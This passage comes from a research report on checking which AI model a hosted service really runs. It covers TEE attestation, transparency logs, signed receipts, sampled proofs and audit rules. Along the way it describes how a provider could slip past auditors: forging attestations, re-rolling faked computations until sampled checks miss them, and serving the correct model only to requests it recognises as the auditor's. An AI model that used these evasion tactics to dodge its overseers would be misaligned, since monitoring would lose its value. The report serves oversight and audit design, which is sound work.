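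The dependable way to do this is to rebuild the program from the published source and compute its measurement. The build has to be *reproducible*, meaning that everyone who repeats it gets exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons. For example, if a tool writes the current time into the program, two builds of the same source a minute apart will have completely different measurements.

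Tinfoil has the software site GitHub build each release and publish the measurement in a public log run by the Sigstore project. A customer's software can then check every connection without rebuilding the program. But as Tinfoil acknowledges in its overview of verification, the log records only which program GitHub built. Auditors still have to rebuild the program to confirm that it matches the published source.

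Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider who should build the program. Users can't be sure that it protects their data if the model's owner builds it, and the owner can't be sure that it protects the weights if the cloud company does. If the build is reproducible, any of them can build the program, because the others can repeat the build and compare the results. If it isn't, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, which takes more work and seems more likely to miss something.

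### What existing services measure

Most companies that use attestation for AI use it to protect privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for the model on a person's phone or computer. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build in a transparency log, and its devices send data only to servers whose measurements match a logged build. Researchers can also run the software in a virtual test environment. *Trustworthy privacy for AI* adds that the servers use Apple's own chips and delete a user's data after each request.

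Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike applies the same idea to Confer, a chatbot that runs its models in TEEs and uses attestation to show users what software is handling their chats. In *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Marlinspike compared ordinary chatbots to "a huge group chat" because so many people can see the conversations. He said even he can't read Confer's chats, and that the big AI companies could build a private service too.

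A private connection alone doesn't show which model is answering. A log of software builds identifies Apple's or Confer's model only if the measurements also cover the weights and somebody can match the weights' digest to a particular model.

Marlinspike is also working with Meta on Muse, an AI agent that acts for its user on a virtual machine in Meta's data centres. According to WIRED, a coming "Confidential VM" version will run each user's machine in a TEE and keep the access keys on the user's own devices. Until then, Meta is technically able to look inside these machines, though its policies forbid it, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta aimed to release the confidential version before the end of the year. It had not yet been released when Fried wrote about it in *Meta's new motto* (2026) in late September.

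Meta plans to publish the compiled programs for the Confidential VM, so outsiders could compute the measurement themselves. But only selected security firms will see the source code. To find out what the software does, everyone else would have to study the machine code or trust those firms.

WhatsApp's Private Processing covers more of the served system than any other service whose documents give details. Meta logs digests of the weights, the system prompts, the software and the thresholds for its "integrity checks". It lets eligible researchers inspect the software but keeps the weights and system prompts secret. An outsider can therefore learn from the log that Meta changed the prompt on a certain day, but not what the new prompt contains.

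An outsider can check that the weights match a digest in the log. This is good evidence that the weights haven't been altered, but weak evidence of which model is running, because only Meta knows which model the digest belongs to. If an auditor had tested the model and recorded its digest, the same log would show whether users were still getting the tested version.

WhatsApp's log is simpler than the key directories in the earlier sections because it isn't a Merkle tree. Cloudflare numbers, timestamps and signs each entry. Model entries expire after some months and operating system entries after some weeks, and a separate list cancels entries that turn out to be unsafe. Two versions of a model can be valid at the same time, so a successful check doesn't by itself show which one Bob got. But Bob can switch on reports, similar to receipts, that save the attestations from every TEE that handled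 his requests, together with Cloudflare's signatures.

The attestation covers the model that reads web search results, but not the search engine that supplies them. When a prompt requires recent information, the model can send up to five short queries out of the TEE. Bob can see the queries and sources, or switch searching off.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers attestation in its Model Vault Encrypted product. *Remote Attestation* says that customers' software checks the deployment before sending any data, and that every answer comes with a certificate. The measurements cover the firmware, the kernel, the inference software, the rules for what may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver. The list doesn't mention weights. They may be part of the inference software, but a customer who cares about model identity should ask Cohere whether they are measured.

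| Service | What it measures or logs besides weights | Does this cover the weights? | Who can match them to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Firmware, kernel, configuration and inference software | Yes | Anyone, if the weights are open |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Firmware, kernel, software, prompts and integrity thresholds | Yes | Only Meta |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Firmware, kernel, inference software, rules and GPU software | Its documentation doesn't say | Not clear |

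### Speed, and testing closed weights

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) estimates that NVIDIA's protections slow ordinary use by about 5–7%. The GPU calculates at its normal speed, but encrypting its traffic with the main processor adds time. Serving software keeps this traffic low by recording all the steps for one token and replaying them with a single instruction.

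An article published by Tinfoil describes how an outside auditor can test a closed model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The developer supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the test. Both agree on the software, and attestation shows each of them that the TEE is running it. The auditor gets the results but never the weights, and the developer doesn't see the auditor's questions.

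Pour Demain, a policy organisation in Brussels, tried this with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. Its test also recorded the model's activations, and the TEE made it 33–38% slower. Most of the slowdown came from switching off the replay method, which meant the processor and GPU had to exchange hundreds of encrypted instructions for every token. That slowdown is still acceptable for a test that may run for a few days.

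McCann-Sayles and Verma say that auditors in such a setup know they are testing the correct weights. But the auditors can't tell whether the public is getting the same weights unless the public service also attests to its weights, so that they can compare the two digests.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an incentive for developers to build such a service. A developer can encrypt its weights and release the decryption key only to a TEE with the right measurement. It could then run its model on a cloud company's computers without letting that company copy the weights. The paper is about keeping weights and user data secret, and doesn't propose that outsiders use the same attestations to identify a model. But a system that checks a TEE's measurement before releasing the key already has much of what outsiders would need to do so.

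### Signing a model's files

A digest of the weights is more useful if people know who published it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, supports a *model signing* project for this purpose. The developer's software lists the digests of all the model's files in a manifest and signs the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains how users can check the signature against a certificate for the signer's identity. The signature can be stored online with the model.

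Google (2025) compares this with the signatures programmers already put on software, which identify the producer and reveal later tampering. Sigstore can tie a signature to an online identity, so developers don't have to guard a signing key for years. If someone uploads an altered Llama model under Meta's name, a user who knows what Meta's signature should look like can reject it.

A signature, like a digest, identifies the files but doesn't show that a host is running them. Tinfoil adds that a compromised server could alter the files after the check, which is why dm-verity checks each block as the program reads it. In a good arrangement, the developer would sign the digest of the genuine weights, and the host's attestation would show that the TEE accepts only weights with that digest.

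### What an audit of WhatsApp's system found

Even if the chips work perfectly, mistakes in the surrounding software can make an attestation misleading. Trail of Bits examined Private Processing before it launched and found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains several of these problems, which any service that uses attestation would need to avoid.

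The measurement has to cover everything that can change how the system behaves, or the system has to treat anything left out as potentially malicious. WhatsApp's system read some of its settings after the processor took the measurement. A malicious insider could have used them to load extra code, and Bob's phone would still have received a valid attestation. Meta now rejects dangerous settings.

The auditors found a similar gap in the tables that list a machine's hardware for the operating system. An attacker could have added a fake device to them and used it to read the TEE's memory. Meta wrote new start-up software that checks these tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

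For a model check, the same kind of gap could let an operator replace the system prompt or switch off a filter without any malicious code. If the software reads the model's name from an unmeasured settings file, the operator can substitute another model by changing one line of that file.

The client also has to check whether the chip has the latest security fixes. WhatsApp's app originally accepted the version that the firmware reported, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version. The app now reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD and rejects anything below a minimum.

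Attestations also have to be fresh. In the version that Trail of Bits examined, the signed statement contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the phone. An attacker who had broken into one TEE could have used its statement and keys indefinitely on a fake server anywhere in the world. Meta responded by adding the random number from the phone. Cohere does the same on AMD machines, while on Intel machines it uses signed tokens that expire within minutes.

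Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were low-severity or informational, and explained why in an appendix to the audit report. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features if developers get hundreds of details right. It blamed the problems on how Meta had built and deployed the system, not on the basic idea of a TEE.

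That conclusion seems fair, but it should reassure outsiders less than it might appear to. Meta has a large security team but still needed an outside firm, Trail of Bits, to find eight serious mistakes, and the firm expects other companies to repeat the same subtle errors. A regulator shouldn't rely on a provider's attestation until an independent reviewer has examined the system that produces it. Such a review can go out of date quickly, as Meta's weekly operating-system updates show.

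### When the suspect owns the machines

A Signal user like Alice owns the phone that holds her private key, whereas an attested AI service's private key sits in a chip that the provider may own, in a building where the provider decides who can enter. If the provider is under suspicion, it has unlimited time with the hardware, unsupervised.

Researchers with physical access to machines have forged attestations. A provider that did this could run any model and still send users a valid signature for the approved one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks, flaws in the chips and tampering before delivery among the risks of the technology itself.

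Critics of private AI make much the same argument. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post about an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that these systems rest on "shaky foundations", particularly against an adversary as powerful as Meta. It recommends running the AI on the user's devices instead. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, also question whether TEEs on a company's servers solve the problem.

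Users could also be sure which model they are using by running it on their own machines, but this works only for open-weight models small enough to fit.

How much a physical attack matters depends on what the provider stands to gain. A discount host can now substitute a model to save money by changing a line in a settings file. With attestation, it would have to attack its own hardware, keep the method working as chips change and hope that none of its engineers reveals it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to ensure that such attacks are not "economically or logically viable". Attestation probably achieves that for a discount host. It is much weaker against a large developer that wants to hide a dangerous change from a regulator, because the developer has more to gain and better engineers.

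One defence is to trust only approved processors, which is possible because each AMD processor signs with its own key. Trail of Bits recommended this, and Meta now publishes a list of authorised machines in an external log. If an attacker extracts a key from a processor bought elsewhere, Bob's phone rejects the key because it isn't on the list. This works well against outsiders but much less well against Meta, which writes the list and owns every machine on it.

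Another of Meta's defences protects privacy but doesn't help much against model substitution. When Bob's phone sets up a session, its request passes through another company, Fastly, which hides his internet address, so Meta's system has to choose a server without knowing who is asking. An attacker who wants to read Bob's messages can't steer him to a compromised machine, and would have to compromise a large share of the machines to have a good chance of getting his request. But a host that substitutes a cheaper model doesn't care which customers get it. If it tampered with a tenth of its machines, it would save money on about a tenth of its requests.

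The user also has to trust the chipmaker. AMD could in principle certify a fake chip, or someone could steal the keys it uses to certify real ones. Meta's paper treats collusion with its hardware suppliers as out of scope, which is reasonable for most purposes because AMD would risk its business by helping one customer cheat. That reasoning doesn't apply when the provider makes its own chips, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute. Then one company designs the chip, owns the machine and runs the model, so it wouldn't need anyone else's help to cheat.

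Checking two manufacturers' chips separately may make attestation harder to defeat. Tinfoil's and WhatsApp's users check the main processor and rely on software inside the TEE to check the GPU. Cohere's client software checks evidence from both, so an attacker would probably have to defeat both AMD's and NVIDIA's protections. However, Cohere relies on NVIDIA's online service to judge the GPU evidence, and on Intel machines it uses a similar service from Intel. Tinfoil avoids such services because it considers relying on them circular. This objection has some merit, but a user who trusts Intel's chips already trusts Intel with the most important part.

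*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the motivation for using trusted execution environments (TEEs) in AI governance is compelling, but it takes seriously the familiar complaints about broken chips and untrustworthy manufacturers. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, suggested that a law could require chipmakers to let outside experts examine their designs under a confidentiality agreement. Such a law would make hidden flaws easier to find, but it wouldn't stop owners from attacking chips that have no such flaws.

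Guarding against the model's owner requires somebody else to control or inspect the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties: the model's owner, the user and the company that provides the computers. A developer can't easily tamper with the chips if its model runs in another company's data centre, and forging an attestation would require the two companies to work together. Anthropic already offers Claude through Amazon and Google, but both have invested in Anthropic, so a regulator might prefer a host with no stake in the developer.

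An inspector could instead visit the developer's own data centre, compare the machines with the published list and seal them against tampering. Outside review has a partial precedent in Amazon's Nitro servers. Amazon says its staff can't get into customers' workloads on these servers, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the security firm NCC Group checked this claim. But NCC Group reviewed a design, and confirming that thousands of machines still match a design, month after month, would take far more work.

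A forged attestation doesn't change the answers a substitute model gives, so an auditor can still use a test like Token-DiFR to catch a host that swaps out an open-weight model. For a closed model, outsiders would have to rely on the custody of the machines or ask for cryptographic proof that the claimed model produced some of the answers.

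## What would a Signal-style check of a deployed AI model look like?

An attestation or a proof ties an answer to a digest, but whoever checks it still has to know which digest to expect. Signal users likewise have to know which key to expect. Signal handles this with a public log, auditors who keep the log consistent, and an app that searches the log for false entries about its user. A service that hosts AI models could have a counterpart for each.

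| Role | Signal | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What people check | Alice's identity key | A *manifest*, a list of the digests of every part of the served system |
| Public list | Phone numbers and usernames, each with a key | Model names, each with one or more manifests |
| Independent copy of the right value | The key on Alice's phone | The manifest digest that an outside auditor recorded during its tests |
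| Separate channel | A meeting or a phone call | The auditor's own report, published where the developer can't edit it |
| Link to actual use | Only Alice's private keys can decrypt Bob's messages | A *receipt*, a signed record that ties an answer to one manifest |
| Notice of a change | "Your safety number has changed" | An update notice that lists which parts changed |
| Log auditors | Sign the log only if it has stayed consistent | The same |
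| Search for false entries | Alice's phone, automatically | The outside auditor, in the log and in sampled answers |

No public AI service has everything in the right-hand column, but researchers have designed most of the parts.

### Designs that already exist

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest design. A developer loads its encrypted weights into a TEE, and an auditor loads its encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes an attestation in a transparency log. The attestation ties the result to the digests of the model and the test. When a user later sends a prompt, the TEE that serves the model fetches those records and stops if the weights don't match. Otherwise it returns the answer with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who gets a toxic answer from a model with a good score can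 use this attestation to show a regulator that the audit missed something.

The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. Most of that gap came from not having a GPU, and TEEs that include GPUs now lose only a few per cent of their speed in ordinary use. A more serious weakness is that the design lets a developer have a rounded copy of its model audited and then serve the full version, on the grounds that the copy is a good approximation. In the prototype, the 4-bit copy scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the 16-bit model scored 58.9%. Given that difference, a safety auditor should insist on testing the version people will use.

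Other proposals cover more of the served system. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) suggests attesting to the sampling and filtering policies as well as the weights, with a signed log entry for every policy change. In *FlashProve-Next*, the provider publishes a single commitment, called the model_id, that covers its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. Solberg assumes a registry that publishes, with each model release, a commitment to the weights and a digest of all the other constants in the calculation.

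A manifest could also include evidence about training. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that trains a model for a developer and signs a list of the datasets, settings and software used. The list covers only training, and the researchers leave deployment to future work.

### One model, from test to release

The example below is hypothetical. It combines parts of these designs with Signal's log auditors, and nobody has deployed the combination.

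A developer is about to release a model called Heron-3. Its manifest has eight entries: the weights, numerical precision, system prompt, misuse filters, retrieval and tools, sampling settings, serving software and routing rules. With *d*₁ to *d*₈ for their digests, the digest of the manifest is the root of a small Merkle tree:

$$M = H\Big(H\big(H(d_1,d_2),H(d_3,d_4)\big),\;H\big(H(d_5,d_6),H(d_7,d_8)\big)\Big)$$

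The tree lets the developer show the auditor one part without revealing the others. To prove that a system prompt belongs to *M*, the developer sends the prompt and three digests and keeps the weights secret.

A real manifest would be longer. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects that companies use to build AI systems and found that they depend on 11,508 software packages. Many of those are for data collection and training, so somebody would have to decide which ones belong in a manifest for serving.

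The check then works like this:

1. **Testing.** The developer runs Heron-3 on attested hardware while the auditor tests it. Every test answer comes with a receipt, so the auditor knows that its results belong to the manifest whose digest begins 7c41. Without these receipts, the developer could run one system in the test and hand over the digest of another. The auditor keeps 7c41 in its own files and prints it in its report.
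2. **Logging.** The developer adds an entry to a public log that links the name "Heron-3" to 7c41.
3. **Signing.** Three log auditors confirm that nobody has altered the older entries, and sign the new version of the log. They don't judge Heron-3.
4. **Answering.** Bob's app sends his question with a fresh random number, and the service returns an answer with a receipt. The app checks the receipt's signature, looks for 7c41 under "Heron-3" in the signed log, and looks for it again in the auditor's report.
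5. **Sampling.** Each month, the auditor sends 300 requests through ordinary accounts. It checks the receipts and then asks for stronger evidence about the same answers, such as a cryptographic proof.
6. **Updating.** The developer changes a misuse filter, which gives a new manifest, 9e02. It logs 9e02 before using it. The auditor sees that only one of the eight digests has changed, repeats the tests that depend on the filter, and decides whether to add 9e02 to its report.

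With *q* for the request, *a* for the answer, *N* for Bob's random number and *t* for the current position in the log, the receipt is

$$\text{receipt} = \text{Sign}_{\text{TEE}}\big(H(q),\,H(a),\,M,\,N,\,t\big)$$

Without *H*(*a*), someone could attach a genuine receipt to a different answer. Without *N*, the service could return an old answer to a similar question, along with its old receipt. Without *t*, it could keep using a manifest that the developer has withdrawn.

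*H*(*q*) shows whether anyone changed the request on the way to the model. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies the same idea to agencies that use AI to help score grant proposals. In that system, the signed record includes digests of both the proposal as it arrived and the cleaned-up text the model read. An appeals board could use them to tell whether someone had cut a section before scoring.

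Suppose the developer starts sending some requests for Heron-3 to a cheaper model. If the developer logs the cheaper model's manifest, the auditor finds an entry it never tested. If the developer doesn't log it, the TEE issues receipts with a digest that isn't in the log, and Bob's app rejects them. If the developer shows Bob a private version of the log, that version lacks the log auditors' signatures. The developer's remaining option is to attack the hardware and forge receipts with the digest 7c41, so the auditor also asks for proofs.

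*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the auditor behave like any other customer until the answer arrives, and only then identify itself and make that request. By then, the service has committed to the data it must use to build the proof, so it can't go back and use the right model.

The provider also mustn't be able to predict or influence which parts of a calculation the auditor will check. *Seal, Then Sample* describes a provider that fakes part of a calculation, works out which parts the check would cover, and starts again if the fake is among them. If it fakes one of 20 parts and the check covers two, each attempt has a 90% chance of escaping detection, so the provider needs about 1.1 attempts on average. The random choice therefore has to come from outside the provider, after it has committed to its data.

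A service could also blame a technical fault for a missing proof whenever the auditor asks about an answer from the cheaper model. Solberg suggests that customers count these refusals. This works only if honest failures are rare, and *FlashProve-Next* aims for an honest service to fail at most about once in a million answers. At that rate, an honest service would be very unlikely to miss two proofs in 300.

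### How many answers to check

Let *p* be the share of answers that come from another model, *d* the chance that a check exposes such an answer, and *n* the number of checks. If the auditor samples at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

If 1% of answers come from another model and every check is reliable, the chance that 300 checks catch at least one of those answers is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That chance is the same whether the service gives a million answers a month or a billion.

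| Share from another model | Chance that a check exposes it | Checks | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 300 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3,000 | 95% |

An audit can find no failures even if some answers came from another model. After 300 reliable checks without a failure, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers came from other models. At 300 checks a month, a developer that uses another model for one answer in 1,000 has a good chance of going undetected in any single month, but about a 97% chance of being caught within a year.

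The third row uses a real detection rate from Guo and colleagues, who have the provider prove how far the served model's word scores were from those of a full-precision copy. They set the alarm to wrongly flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. At that setting, a check caught more than 40% of answers from a smaller substitute model, but in one case only 1.3% of answers from a copy rounded to 8 bits. If a provider used that rounded copy for 1% of answers, an auditor would need about 23,000 checks to have a 95% chance of catching it. Guo and colleagues suggest about 3,000 checks a day, which are meant to catch providers who cheat on at least a tenth of requests.

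Even a proof may reliably detect only large changes. By default, *FlashProve-Next* checks 315 random pieces of the work behind an answer. This reliably catches a provider that broke the rules for at least half of the computation or half of the tokens. A complete swap of models is well past that limit, but a provider that replaced 49% of the tokens could pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires checking 2,073 pieces, which is about 6.6 times as much work.

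False alarms limit the auditor too. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 300 checks of a completely honest service have a 95% chance of raising at least one alarm, the same chance as for a service that cheats on 1% of answers. Guo and colleagues would accuse a provider only after four flagged answers in a day of 3,000 checks, a rule that would wrongly accuse an honest provider less than once in ten million days.

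All these figures assume that the auditor's requests are independent and that the service treats them like everyone else's. Both assumptions can easily fail. In Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have later messages sent there too. If a service assigns each account to one server, and 1% of accounts get the wrong model, an auditor who sends 300 requests from one account has only a 1% chance of finding it. Sending one request from each of 300 accounts raises the chance to 95%. If the service recognises nine in ten of those requests and answers them with the right model, only the other 30 can reveal the wrong one, and the chance falls to 26%.

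Ristea and Mavroudis recommend that auditors vary their accounts, locations, internet addresses and patterns of use. Maintaining 300 believable accounts may well be more work than checking 300 proofs. Customers' own apps could help. If Bob's app asked for a proof of one in every 10,000 of his answers, picked at random, the service would have no auditor's account to recognise. Bob would have to agree to share the questions behind those answers with whoever checked the proofs.

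### Who knows the right model?

Alice's phone generated her identity key, so it can recognise a false one immediately. Nobody outside the developer can check Heron-3 that way. They have to rely instead on the auditor's record of 7c41, which exists only because somebody wrote it down during the tests.

Suppose the auditor's report doesn't include the digest of the system it tested. The developer shows the auditor system A, logs the manifest of system B on launch day and serves B for a year. Nobody alters an entry in the log, the log auditors sign it every hour, every receipt matches, and all 3,600 sampled proofs pass. These results are good evidence that the public has used a single system all year, but they are no evidence that anyone tested it. If the auditor had printed A's digest in its report, Bob's app would have found the mismatch on the first day.

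Safety reports today rarely contain anything that readers could use to check which model a developer is serving. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of nine developers, Anthropic, ties its evaluations to a fixed version that customers can request. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't explain how these names correspond. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the evaluations used the released version, but it gives some dangerous-capability scores as the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is sensibly cautious, but it prevents readers from attaching those scores to one system. Printing a digest of the tested version beside each score would solve this problem.

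An auditor's record is still a weaker reference than Alice's key. Under McMillion's draft standard, the owner of a log entry is either someone who makes every change to it or someone the operator must inform of every change. The auditor could be the second kind of owner for Heron-3. But Alice's phone can check a new key instantly, while the auditor may need days to test a new model and can only call the new entry untested until it finishes.

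An auditor may also have a reason to approve a doubtful update if it depends on the developer for its fees, whereas Alice gains nothing by accepting a false key for her own account. Having two or three auditors with separate records would reduce this risk, for the same reason that Signal's app requires more than one log auditor.

And the record covers only what the auditor did. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a digest of trained weights can't be used to check how the developer produced them, because nobody can repeat the training and get exactly the same file. If a developer says it trained Heron-3 without copyrighted books, the digest 7c41 is not evidence for or against that claim.

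### Secrets

Developers will object that manifests expose trade secrets, and a plain digest of something short might do so, though a digest of the weights doesn't. For example, if a filter blocks requests that score above a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, anyone can hash all 101 possible thresholds and see which one matches. The developer therefore has to mix random data into each part before hashing it, and show that data only to the auditor.

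Some secrecy is in the public interest. Bicakci notes that applicants who knew an agency's exact scoring rules would tailor their proposals to the model instead of proposing better science. In his design, an auditor can confirm that the agency used the approved rules without showing them to applicants. There is a similar reason to keep misuse filters secret, since they work less well once attackers can study them.

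The log would still reveal when something changed. Competitors could count how often the developer revises its filters, and an attacker might try again after each revision. The developer could tell the auditor immediately which part had changed and publish that detail a few weeks later. This seems a small sacrifice for a record that nobody can rewrite.

### Constant updates and experiments

If Bob's app warned him about every new manifest, he would soon ignore the warnings, as Signal users do when safety numbers change. The app should warn him only about changes that the auditor has not accepted.

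Abraham and Bucknall suggest sorting the changes by the response each would require. A new dangerous capability or a large shift in what the model refuses would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour would require new documentation. A change to a component, such as the system prompt or the routing, would require a log entry within a fixed time.

An auditor can read a new system prompt and form a view of what it will do, but nobody can do that with billions of weights, so any change to the weights should require new tests. Parts of the system can also interact. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a search index that works only with the model that built it, a dependency that no software currently enforces. An auditor should therefore approve whole manifests, because parts that passed separately may fail together. Two sets of weights, three prompts, four filters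 and five software builds make 120 combinations, and no auditor will test them all, so the developer has to choose the few it means to use.

Urgent repairs need an exception. If a developer discovers that a filter lets through instructions for making a nerve agent, it shouldn't wait a week for approval to fix it. It can log the repair, deploy it and have the auditor test it afterwards. Bob's app would mark the new manifest as logged but untested.

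Experiments on small groups of users are harder to check. If a developer gives 1% of customers a trial version under the old name, the auditor's sampling can't distinguish this from a secret swap. The scheme can solve this by allowing a name to have several manifests at once, provided that the developer logs each one before the trial begins. Bob's receipt then shows which version he got. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a system that already works this way for training on data from people's devices. Before any device uploads data, the system's operators log every program that may later process it, and third-party auditors can read the whole list without owning a device.

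The same approach works for many data centres. Different chips need different compiled software, so Heron-3 might have one manifest for each type of chip, all with the same weights, prompt and filters. The auditor can run its full tests on one and a shorter set on the others. It shouldn't skip any, because two of Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected only particular hardware or software. Other companies that host the model need their own entries. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so customers of the two services use different systems even when the weights are identical.

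### What it would cost

Each sampled FlashProve proof takes roughly 70 to 90 times as much computing as ordinary inference, so 300 of them take about as much as 21,000 to 27,000 normal answers. A service that gives ten million answers a day would use less than 0.3% of one day's computing on these proofs each month.

The service also has to store some data about every answer in case the auditor asks about it. Guo and colleagues estimate about a kilobyte per token for the largest open models. Ten million 500-token answers a day would take up five terabytes. Since the auditor asks immediately, the service could delete the data after an hour and never hold more than about 0.2 terabytes. In their tests, this record-keeping reduced the number of answers a service could produce by at most 1%.

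Attested hardware for the whole service and staff to repeat the safety tests would each cost more. A developer that updates its model every two months would need six rounds of testing a year, plus smaller rounds for prompts and filters. Testing is probably the largest cost in the scheme, but most of it isn't due to the log, because a developer that wants its safety results to describe its current product has to repeat the tests anyway.

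### Developers who decline

Receipts, attestations and proofs all need the developer's help. Without it, the auditor can still check from outside by comparing new answers with old ones. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that the auditor keep two sets of test questions, a public set that anyone can repeat and a secret set that changes over time. If answers to the public questions stay the same while answers to the secret ones shift, the developer has probably tuned its system to the public questions. Comparing answers can provide useful evidence of a change, but it doesn't prove which model is running.

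The auditor can also limit what it certifies. It can write that the system it reached through a particular test account between 3 and 14 May passed certain tests, and that the developer offers no way to confirm that customers get the same system, rather than writing that Heron-3 is safe. If a competitor's report included a digest, large customers would notice that this one didn't.

### A signed label or full attestation?

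A developer could start with a much simpler measure, adding a signed field to every answer that names the configuration that produced it. The researcher who found different refusal rates on two routes to Gemini suggested this. It needs no special hardware and only one digital signature per answer. Some hosts already publish similar information. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Replicate identifies every deployment by a digest of its content and keeps old versions available, and Together AI lists the numerical precision of each model.

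*FlashProve-Next* dismisses signed receipts because the signer is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. That objection holds for deliberate lies, but a signed field would still catch many other problems.

| What happens | Signed field alone | Attested receipt, log and auditor's record |
|---|---|---|
| Some regions or test groups get another version | Shows it | Shows it |
| A fault sends requests to the wrong server | Shows it, if that server fills in the field itself | Shows it |
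| A reseller swaps the model or adds hidden instructions | Shows it, if the signature covers the request and the answer | Shows it |
| The developer launches a system that the auditor never tested | Shows it only if the developer labels it honestly and the auditor kept a digest | Shows it |
| The developer puts a false label on a cheaper model | Misses it | Shows it, unless someone has broken the hardware |
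| The auditor tested the right system but overlooked a danger | Misses it | Misses it |

For the second row, the server that computes the answer has to write the label, and it should take the label from the files it has loaded. A careless developer could instead have the front end copy the name the customer asked for into the field. A misrouted request would then be labeled with the requested model even though a different one answered.

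A false signed label is also riskier for a developer than no label, because every customer holds a signed statement that an employee or a court with access to the server records could show was untrue. A developer that signs nothing can say it never promised a particular configuration. The risk of exposure may deter a company that wants to save a little money, but probably not one that is hiding a dangerous change from a regulator and expects nobody to see the server records.

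Most of the incidents in 2025 and 2026 with publicly known causes resulted from updates, faults or mislabelled test versions. Signed fields, together with digests in safety reports, would have revealed many of them, and developers could introduce both without waiting for better hardware or faster proofs. Attested receipts and sampled proofs are worth the extra resources when a regulator's decision depends on which model is being served and the developer would gain by lying about it.

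## What do laws and testing agreements let outside auditors check today?

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a developer to prove that the model it tested is the one it serves. Both require developers to describe their models and report important changes, but largely let the developer decide which changes are important. Bills before the US Congress would give outside auditors far more access, and some would make it possible to check that the tested and served models match, without requiring that check.

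### Europe's Code of Practice

Developers of the most powerful models can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer must send a Model Report before releasing a model to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules.

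The report covers much of what an identity check would need. It describes each version on the market, explains how their risks and safeguards differ, and includes the system prompt. But all of this is the developer's own description. The chapter doesn't require a digest of any version, so the AI Office could read that version 2 has a stricter filter than version 1 and still not know which one is answering a user in Madrid.

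The standard form in the Code's separate Transparency chapter has a field for evidence of a model's authenticity. It suggests a hash for a model that people download, or a web address for a hosted service. A hash identifies the model's files, but a web address only shows where to send requests. The suggested evidence is therefore weaker for closed models, which outsiders find hardest to check.

Each Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. With a few hundred samples, the Office could send the same inputs to the public service and compare the answers, much as Gao and colleagues did with Llama models. This check would need no new law. A determined developer could evade it, because the developer knows which samples it handed over. The check would also raise false alarms if the developer had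 run the tests with its safeguards switched off.

Developers' duties depend on how much a model has changed. They must run lighter tests at trigger points that they define themselves, such as a period of time or an amount of further training. They must repeat the full risk assessment before what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a "significant update". OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have only a subtle effect, so a rule like this might not have required a full assessment.

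The chapter applies to models but states that the surrounding software also affects risk. A developer that builds its model into its own product must also monitor the model there. This monitoring should help detect faults like those in Claude Code in 2026, which a test through the API would have missed.

### Access after release

The Code also requires developers to give independent evaluators free access once a model is on the market. Evaluators get the most capable version on sale, its reasoning where available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A developer is exempt from these requirements if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one.

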